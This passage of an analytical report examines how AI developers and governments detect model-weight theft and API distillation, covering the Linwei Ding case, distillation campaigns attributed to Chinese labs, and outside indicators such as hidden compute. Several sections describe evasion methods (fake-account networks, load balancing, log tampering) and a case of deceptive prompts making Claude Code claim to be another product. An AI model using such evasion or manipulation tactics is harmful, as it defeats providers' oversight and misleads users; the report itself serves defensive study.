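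Most of the alleged warning signs would have meant little before staff found a recorder in a conference room during a physical search. Employees walk past conference rooms all the time, and a fairly new employee might well ask where the rooms are and how many people they hold. The search started the investigation, and digital records of this behavior then helped investigators identify a suspect within days.

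### Linwei Ding's uploads

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors quoted in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) said he began copying confidential files in May 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. Over the next year, they said, he copied more than 500 files to his own account on Google's cloud service. They later put the total above 1,000 files, and the evidence included more than 2,000 pages.

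The files described technology for training large models. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), they covered Google's custom chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. In 2023 Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Documents in the case indicated that the company planned to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left Google.

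An alarm based on data volume would have had little chance of catching Ding. Even if each of the 2,000 pages took up a megabyte, the total would be two gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can send in 16 seconds. Ding also uploaded them to a cloud service run by Google, his own employer.

The March 2024 indictment describes how Google discovered Ding's uploads. In early December 2023 the company noticed him uploading more files, this time to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the material. At the end of the month, after he had resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Google had the records all along but had not noticed the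 first upload for about 19 months.

The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announced the original indictment, which had four counts of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors later expanded it to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, and a jury convicted Ding on all fourteen in January 2026 after an 11-day trial. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions because he found insufficient evidence that Ding had intended or known that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

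On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports an additional $25,000 fine, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

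Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That may have helped Ding in court, but it is uncomfortable for Google's security team, because a more careful employee might have gone unnoticed for longer than his 19 months. The case is less informative about the theft of weights, because documents are much smaller than weights and many more people need to read them.

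### When the logs show nothing

OpenAI's statement about Alfozan came four days after his arrest, while the FBI was still investigating. How reassuring such a statement should be depends on how likely the company was to find signs if a theft had taken place. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a theft before anyone checks the logs, and $d$ the probability that the check would reveal one. If the check finds nothing, the probability of a theft falls to

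$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}$$

Consider a company that sees a 10% chance that someone took the weights over 33 days. If its monitoring had an 82% chance of catching the transfer, finding nothing lowers the probability of theft to 2%. If the monitoring had only a 3.2% chance, finding nothing lowers it to 9.7%, which is very little evidence against theft.

Many things can make $d$ low. The thief might have copied the weights onto a drive, or taken them from a backup or a partner's computer that the developer doesn't monitor. An employee who steals them using approved access leaves an ordinary log entry. An intruder who gains administrator privileges may be able to edit the log or switch it off, which is why RAND recommends hardware protection for logs at its fourth level. Records of encrypted traffic may show its volume and destination but not its contents.

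Logs may also be deleted before anyone discovers an intrusion. The SolarWinds attackers went unnoticed for about 14 months, so a victim that kept detailed logs for a year would have lost the first two months by the time the attack was discovered. In Ding's case the records still existed, but for a long time nobody had a reason to search them.

A developer can estimate $d$ by staging thefts and counting how many its security team catches. A precise estimate takes many drills. If the team catches all 20 staged thefts, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, since $0.86^{20}$ is about 5%. The drills also cover only the methods the testers thought of, and a capable state may know others.

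It also helps to keep copies of the logs where the administrators of the main systems can't change them, and to compare the total data sent out with the amount that customers' answers should account for. Neither measure would reveal that someone had carried the weights out on a drive. A developer whose logs show no sign of theft might first learn of it when its model turns up somewhere else, which is one reason Brown and colleagues recommend planting an identifying mark in the weights beforehand.

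## Detecting extraction through a model's public interface

A company that distils someone else's model never touches the weight files, so limits on outgoing data and decoy files don't catch it. It queries the model through the same channels as paying customers, usually the API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests automatically. The provider can log each request's time, account, payment method and network address. It therefore has plenty of evidence of distillation, but scattered among requests from a very large number of legitimate customers.

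### Why one request looks harmless

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of the prompts distillers use, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". A legitimate user, such as a consultant, might send the same prompt. According to Anthropic, the pattern becomes clear when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

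If one request in 10,000 comes from a distiller, and distillers use this style of prompt 20 times as often as other customers, a request in this style has only a 0.2% chance of coming from a distiller. A provider that blocked every such request would turn away 500 legitimate requests for each one from a distiller.

If a few hundred unconnected accounts would normally send 200 such prompts a month in total, and a group of that size sends 40,000, that is too many to be coincidence, and something connects the accounts. The cause may not be distillation. An insurer, for example, might run a million claims through one fixed prompt, but it would normally use one company account and would have no reason to open 300 in different names.

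### Signals in the traffic

Distillers concentrate on whatever is most useful for training. The campaigns Anthropic described in February focused on coding, the use of software tools, and agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out tasks with many steps). A software company also sends mostly coding requests, so the subject alone is weak evidence of distillation. But the company's requests tend to concern its own product, while a distiller wants many different examples of the same skill.

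Requests for a model's reasoning are more suspicious. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Сизов (2026) explains in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* that Anthropic usually shows customers only a summary of these steps. The full version is valuable because a new model can learn the method from it as well as the answer. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. A teacher might occasionally make such a request, but would not make many thousands of them.

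Other signals come from the accounts. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. It interpreted this as load balancing, or dividing work among accounts to finish faster and avoid drawing attention to any one of them. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, and for personal subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. Most real customers try a model before relying on it, although a business that switches providers may start at full volume. Subscriptions can cost much less than paying per request, and the agencies say Chinese companies bought them in bulk for teams of developers to share.

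A provider can combine these clues by linking accounts. If accounts A and B share a payment card, B and C use the same network address, and C and D switch to a new model in the same minute, the provider can link A to D even though no single clue connects them. This method can also implicate innocent people, because everyone in a university or on the same private network may appear to have one address. A careful provider would give a shared card more weight than a shared address and require several links before closing an account.

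Linked accounts may also lead only to a middleman. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so distillers use resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic calls "hydra clusters". One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Finding all 20,000 accounts would identify the reseller, but Anthropic would still have to work out which requests came from an AI company, and which company it was.

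Using more accounts also makes each one look more ordinary. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That averages 26 exchanges per account per day, which an office worker could easily match. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives later figures for Alibaba of 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak, each account would have averaged about 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A simple limit per account would catch accounts this busy but miss those averaging 26 exchanges a day.

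Some newer extraction methods avoid the usual signals. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises cases in which companies silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude, or bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. Real customers ask varied questions, so their requests don't look like one template with the details changed. A company that trains on purchased transcripts may never have sent Anthropic a request.

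### Anthropic's February disclosure

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had identified each company with "high confidence" from matching network addresses, request metadata (the information that accompanies a request), features of the computer systems involved and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their platforms.

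| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | What tied the campaign to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; politically acceptable replies | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
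| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, with less than 1% of the total, but its requests gave unusually clear signs of their purpose. In some, Claude graded answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that it earns higher scores on tasks. DeepSeek also asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Such material is obviously useful to a Chinese AI developer, but to few other customers.

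Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. If there were 500 accounts, each would have handled an average of 6,800 exchanges. Later, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's extraction campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The switch shows that someone was watching Anthropic's releases and could redirect millions of requests at once. It would be strange for thousands of unrelated customers to switch together like this, though an ordinary business might upgrade just as quickly.

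The evidence tying accounts to named staff may be the strongest, but outsiders can't judge it because Anthropic didn't disclose which details matched. A login from a company's internal network would be hard to explain away, but anyone could type a researcher's name into a registration form. Even a solid match to a researcher wouldn't prove that the company ordered the work, although 13 million exchanges are far too many for a personal project.

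Other providers have reported similar activity. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models and get around its access restrictions. Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. These companies all have a commercial interest in the accusation, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. But they examined different logs, so Anthropic is less likely to have made an innocent mistake about DeepSeek.

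By September the reported scale was much larger. Сизов puts the total in Anthropic's newer report at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, with about three quarters of the exchanges coming from Alibaba's. Adding that figure to the 28.8 million from June could count many exchanges twice, because the two periods overlap.

### The joint advisory of 8 September

In their advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies inferred this awareness and presented no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. The inference is plausible for an industry that Beijing watches closely, but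 API traffic could hardly establish it, because a provider's logs may show who sent a request but not which officials knew about it.

The agencies recommended three actions to American AI companies:

- Detect and block suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour.
- Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful.
- Share intelligence among model providers, cloud platforms and the aggregators that resell access to several models.

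Sharing information among providers is probably the most useful of these for attribution. A distiller can split its requests among several providers, and each then sees only modest use. Finding the same payment card at three companies would be much more informative. However, SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established system for sharing this much information, and that the agencies didn't specify who should organise one.

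Altered answers are a gamble on the provider having identified the right customer. The agencies suggest shallower reasoning, a different correct route to the answer, or changes of style, all without telling the account holder. A legitimate business that the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers and might never find out why. Distillers are also prepared for this, because the agencies describe systems that check the quality of answers for signs of such countermeasures and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. (A distinctive change of style could also serve as a planted mark, if it survived into the finished model.)

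The advisory isn't wholly independent of Anthropic's disclosure. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours appears in both, and SecureWorld says the agencies cited industry disclosures about proxy networks. The agencies add details, such as an allegation that MiniMax used deceptive prompts to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. Readers can't tell how much of the rest came from intelligence work and how much from the companies' reports.

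### The dates in the DeepSeek list

According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. Some of the 12 didn't exist by mid-2025. DeepSeek has released several versions of both R1 and V3, so the table compares each American model's release date with that of the first DeepSeek version to come out afterwards.

| American model on the list | Public release | Next R1 or V3 version |
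|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

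If "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, every model on the list came out before at least one version that DeepSeek could have trained on its answers. Several of the gaps are very short, though. DeepSeek had only six days to use Claude Sonnet 4's answers in R1-0528, so V3.1 is more plausible. It had two weeks to use GPT-5's answers in V3.1, so V3.2 is more plausible for those.

Assuming a later version of a DeepSeek model does not resolve the problem with the collection dates. "Mid-2025" might include the release of Grok 4 in July, but hardly that of GPT-5 in August and certainly not that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Early access to unreleased models from both Anthropic and OpenAI seems very unlikely. More probably, the agencies gave the wrong end date or merged records of an earlier campaign with those of a later one. They also write that the campaign has been running "since at least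 late 2024", which would be consistent with collection continuing well into the autumn of 2025.

The original R1, which caused such a stir in January 2025, came out before most of the models on the list. Its developers could have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not Claude 3.7 or anything later. This weakens one of the agencies' other points. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, released in December 2024, so most of the list is irrelevant to it. (DeepSeek's own report on V3 does acknowledge that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments.)

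The list for Moonshot has oddities too. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models in it, but the agencies list both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and its nickname, Nano Banana. Another entry, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight OpenAI model, so using it doesn't require fake accounts. Whoever compiled the list seems to have combined names from several sets of records without checking them closely. These errors make the lists poor evidence for any precise claim about which model's answers went into which product, but they don't show that the campaigns were invented. Anthropic had already described DeepSeek's and Moonshot's campaigns in February.

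### Fifteen days to copy Fable 5

The most disputed allegation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 15 July 2026. A week later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology by distilling models including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had become public only on 1 July, and wrote sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

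Xian's reply is a good rebuttal to the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5's answers, but a weaker one to the agencies' later allegation that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Moonshot could have had a nearly finished model on 1 July and fine-tuned it on new Fable 5 answers in the remaining two weeks.

A rough calculation shows that this was feasible. At the peak rate reported for Alibaba, a distiller could collect 10 million exchanges in less than four days. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 10 billion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, training a model that uses 50 billion weights per token would take

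$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{10} = 3 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations}$$

or about 21 hours on 100 chips that each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. Moonshot would also need time to filter the data and test the result. The schedule is tight but possible, and it leaves little room for anything beyond late improvements.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) mentions one illicit distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. This is consistent with the accusation that someone distilled Fable 5. Establishing that Fable 5's answers reached K3 before its launch would require dated training records, or at least dated requests.

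### The replies from China

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press after the advisory. The Chinese foreign ministry urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, but also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). In July the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models. This may well be true, and Chinese developers often publish their weights for others to use, but it doesn't answer the allegation that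 Chinese companies got access through fake accounts.

Chen and Li also complain that the agencies provided no evidence. The criticism is fair for the lists of models, which come without supporting logs. A provider has good reasons to withhold its logs, since they contain customers' data and would help distillers avoid detection. But it could show them to an independent examiner in confidence. Without a check like this, people outside the American companies and government have to take the identifications on trust.

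Researchers who objected to the White House's claims about K3 also pointed to the lack of evidence, and some highlighted Moonshot's technical innovations. Others argued that copyright doesn't protect a model's answers. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how many commentators were more interested in Anthropic's own record when it made its accusations in February. The company had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement is relevant to how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not to whether its logs are accurate.

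### How much a model owes to the answers

The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This claim goes well beyond that evidence, because heavy collection shows that a company thought the answers were worth having, but not how much worse its model would have been without them.

Counts of exchanges are an uncertain guide even to the amount of training data. A count may include other customers' requests that a reseller mixed in, and it will miss exchanges from any accounts the provider failed to find. Some answers never become training data. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code for its own programming, and a company that secretly passes customers' questions to Claude may only want to give them better answers. A developer might also discard most of what it collects as too low in quality.

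The amounts look tiny as a share of all training text. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they totaled 300 million tokens, while DeepSeek trained the original V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 50,000 times as many. But a model learns general knowledge and language from most of that text, and it can learn a particular skill from a much smaller set of good examples. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples, most of them worked reasoning, when it trained smaller models on R1's answers. So 150,000 exchanges could matter a lot if DeepSeek chose them well, or very little if it already had better ones.

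The proper test is to train the model again without the answers. Let $S$ be a model's score on some test, $D$ the rest of its training data, $X$ the answers taken from the American model, and $Y$ whatever the company would have used instead. The contribution of the answers is then

$$S(D + X) - S(D + Y)$$

The choice of $Y$ can change the conclusion. Suppose the model scores 70 when trained with Claude's answers, 60 with nothing in their place, and 68 with answers from a free open-weight model. Claude's answers add 10 points compared with nothing, but only two compared with the open-weight model's answers, which are the realistic alternative. A real comparison would need separate tests for coding, reasoning and other skills, and only the company that trained the model has the data to run it.

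Just Security favours sanctions against the companies but accepts that outsiders will struggle to measure how much a campaign improved a model. The benefit probably varies with the skill the company wanted to copy and its ability to use the data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI industry. Even Kratsios hedged in an April memo, writing that foreign models "appear" to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

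The companies' efforts do suggest that the benefit was more than trivial. If each exchange had cost Alibaba five cents, 151 million would have cost about $7.5 million, and it would have been odd to keep spending that much on data that didn't help. Stolen credit cards and shared subscriptions may have made the real cost much lower. Tests on the finished model's answers can add evidence that it learned from a particular source, but it will also be hard to measure how much of its ability came from that source. A company that wanted to clear its name could let an examiner see its training data and the dates on which it collected each part, but this would expose many of its methods.

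## Outside signs that a state or company holds a stolen model

If the holder of a stolen model never publishes it or sells access, outsiders have no weights to compare and no outputs to test. They can only look for side effects, such as a laboratory that suddenly improves, a training run that nobody can find, unusual chip purchases, hacking tools in a familiar style, or people who talk. All of these can also have ordinary causes. Nobody has publicly identified a stolen frontier model this way, so the case for these signs rests mostly on proposals and on methods that worked for other problems, such as finding hidden cannabis farms.

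In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal a model called Agent-2 from about 25 servers in under two hours, and a Chinese company uses it privately to speed up its research. The White House learns of the theft because the developer's traffic monitor detects an unusual transfer. If the monitor had missed it, American officials would have had to infer the theft from what the Chinese company did next.

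### A sudden jump in ability

To recognise a jump in capability, an analyst has to know what progress to expect. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, puts Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind over the previous two years. A stolen model that was four months old would fall within that range, so the theft could go unnoticed.

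Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, is an example of a jump. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and second only to Claude Fable 5 on another. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it much weaker at hacking. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Across 41 tasks, K3 never built an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the best American models did so on 20.

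A straight copy of one of those American models should have been about as good at hacking as the original. K3's uneven results are therefore evidence against a copy, and fit distillation or Moonshot's own work better. They don't rule out private distillation from a stolen model, which could produce equally uneven results. The testers could learn this only because Moonshot had released K3. CNAS (2026) counted five CAISI reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and August 2026, but CAISI can't test a model that it can't obtain. Remler thinks some questions, including how the Chinese military uses advanced AI, can probably be fully assessed only in classified settings.

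The benefits of a secretly held model would show up indirectly, perhaps in a laboratory's next public model or in how quickly a hacking unit found new software flaws. Better algorithms could produce the same improvement. Moonshot AI claims on Kimi K3's download page that the new design has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2. At the historical rate of one doubling every eight months, that gain would take about 11 months. K2 came out a year before K3, so the claimed gain is roughly what the trend would predict.

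Distillation can also cause a jump, as can stolen know-how, the subject of RAND's 2026 study. Sometimes the analyst had the wrong baseline. Someone who underestimates a rival will mistake its ordinary progress for theft, and overestimating the rival may hide a real jump. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI. It also reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the incautious rush to build the atomic bomb on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress.

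### From 5% to 17%

Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% chance that a particular laboratory holds a stolen model. The analyst would expect a sudden jump in 60% of cases where the laboratory has one and in 15% of cases where it doesn't. If the laboratory then makes such a jump, the chance of theft becomes

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.15} \approx 17\%$$

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 laboratories like this one, 50 have a stolen model, and 30 of those make a jump. About 142 of the 950 innocent laboratories also make one. So only 30 of the roughly 172 laboratories that jump have a stolen model, and a government that retaliated against all of them would be wrong about five times in six. This example shows why *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises caution about treating indicators of AI progress as "trip wires" that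 automatically trigger a response.

A second sign helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If it also has a 60% chance of appearing when there was a theft and a 15% chance when there wasn't, it is again four times as likely under theft, and the probability of theft rises to 46%. The table shows how much this result depends on the starting probability.

| Chance of theft beforehand | After a jump | After a second, independent sign |
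|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 5% | 17% | 46% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% |

Independence is a demanding condition because it requires that innocent laboratories that improve suddenly be no more likely than other innocent laboratories to show the second sign. Suppose the second sign is that nobody can find a training run. A laboratory with a hidden data centre full of smuggled chips would show both signs without having stolen any model. If 45% of the innocent laboratories that improve suddenly also lack a visible training run, the second sign raises the chance of theft only from 17% to 22%.

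All these percentages are illustrative, because there are no confirmed thefts from which to measure them. The 15% is the most troublesome because it depends on how well the analyst understands honest progress. If the true figure is 30%, the first jump raises the chance of theft to under 10%.

The 60% figure depends on how the thief uses the model. If a state gave it only to a small hacking unit, a visible jump might follow in just 20% of cases. Seeing a jump would then raise the chance of theft from 5% to only 6.6%, and seeing none would lower it to 4.7%, so the absence of a jump is almost no evidence against theft by a careful thief.

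### A training run that nobody can find

A company that stole its model didn't have to train it, so a capable model with no sign of a training run might be stolen. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that finishing a training run of $10^{27}$ operations within two years would take about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running constantly and 32 megawatts of electricity, as much as 26,000 American homes use. Finishing in three months would take eight times as many chips and about 256 megawatts.

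A site that large is hard to hide from satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellite surveillance reliably detects data centres above about 10 megawatts, mostly from their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has already used satellite images, permits and company documents to map many of the largest AI sites.

But the map has large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had found the buildings for only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million chips to their owners, but between hundreds of thousands and millions had no known owner. Parshall's 20,000 chips are 0.1% of the total. Epoch was looking only for large sites, and a more thorough search would find more, but for now an honest developer's training run could easily be missing from the map.

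Even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, because AI companies rent computing power and sometimes keep the arrangement secret, according to Epoch, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The data centre may also be in another country. Just Security describes Chinese laboratories physically carrying training data to clusters in Southeast Asia, and cites a senior US official's statement that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. In K3's case, The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3* reports Michael Kratsios's statement that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. If he is right, an analyst who watched only sites in China would have underestimated Moonshot's computing power.

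Developers can also divide training among many small sites that exchange updates over the internet. Rahman (2026) models this for sites small enough to escape a proposed registration rule, and Parshall uses the same simulator. Both study what is feasible, and Parshall acknowledges that nobody knows exactly how much efficiency a frontier-scale run would lose this way.

Some jumps in capability need very little training. DeepSeek gave R1 its reasoning ability by further training its existing V3 model, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites a cost of about $294,000 for the reinforcement learning. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for 500 chips for 12 days. Anyone could do something similar today with an open-weight model, and satellite images would not reveal it.

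### Running a model takes one server

Using a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, mainly because it involves far fewer tokens. A frontier model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, while a small team using the finished model may need only a few hundred billion in a year. Training also takes about three times as much computing power per token.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. If a hacking unit processed a billion tokens a day with a model like this, a year's work at two operations per weight would take

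$$2 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.65 \times 10^{11}) \approx 7.6 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

which is about one 13,000th of Parshall's training run.

The unit would still need enough memory to hold all the weights. At half a byte each, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Such a server draws roughly 20 kilowatts with cooling, based on Parshall's figure of 18 kilowatts for a slightly older type. The training site would use about 32 megawatts, or 1,600 times as much. A satellite that can spot a data centre of that size could not spot one server in an office basement.

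Electricity meters are more sensitive. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, from sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, looked for gaps between the power it sent down each line and the amount customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%. So utilities have shown they can find loads this small on their own networks. Parshall proposes using the same method to find hidden AI chips, and has tested parts of it on recorded data from real buildings.

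About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, so the amount of power used wouldn't be enough to reveal a server. Parshall looks instead at timing, because AI training runs around the clock while most businesses close at night. In one sample of buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% typically had average use above 90% of their peak. If a hacking unit used its model during office hours, its power use would look much more like that of an ordinary business.

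The server could also share a meter with a factory or a large office. Parshall accepts that grid data wouldn't directly reveal chips hidden this way, and proposes physical inspections, around 30,000 a year in many scenarios. Those scenarios involve a secret training network with many sites, and inspectors need to find only one of them. With 200 sites, visiting about 1.5% of the possible hosts at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. To have the same chance of finding a single server, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the hosts.

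Parshall also studied the American grid. To study another country's grid, a foreign intelligence service would need to hack that country's utilities or recruit someone inside them. A state that had stolen a model could also put it in a military data centre that already uses plenty of power.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that power use may show whether chips are training a model or running one, and Parshall cites work by Kimpson and colleagues that distinguishes the two at a facility's meter. But even perfect readings would not show whether the model is stolen, because a server running a stolen model uses power in much the same way as one running a free model of the same size and design.

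### Buying more chips

A thief who wanted to run thousands of copies of a stolen model for automated research would need many servers. An organisation that bought far more hardware than its known models required might be running a secret model.

Ordinary demand for chips makes this hard to judge. Remler reports that the Chinese company Tencent's chatbot passed 50 million daily users during the Lunar New Year holiday, and that in March millions of people in China began using an open-source agent program with Chinese models. Military buyers also need chips to run lawful models. Just Security cites the Jamestown Foundation, which documented dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and an analysis of nearly 3,000 AI-related military contracts by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's work shows that procurement records can reveal a good deal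 about who is adopting AI, but they are less likely to reveal a secret programme, because the people running it have every reason to keep its purchases out of the records.

Secret chip purchases are also weak evidence of a stolen model, because a company that can't buy chips legally has to hide its purchases whether it trains its own models or runs someone else's. A working paper by CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), linked in IAPS's *The Hidden AI Frontier*, catalogues evidence of substantial chip smuggling into China. Schwartz reported in The Information that the US Commerce Department was formally investigating in July whether companies such as Moonshot had access to advanced American chips.

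An order for servers sized to run a large model would be more suspicious if the buyer had no known large model of its own and showed no interest in the free ones. Even then, the most likely explanation might be that the buyer has a model it hasn't announced.

### Hacking tools in a familiar style

A hacking group with a better model should be able to attack more targets. In a case Lee describes, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware. Because these models are open, the groups did not need to steal them.

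The tools themselves might contain better clues, such as how a program is organised or the comments in its code. Remler proposes that American developers and the government share information through a new centre and develop "signatures of AI-driven exploitation". This is still a proposal. Dream could not identify the model behind the July attack on Taiwan's government.

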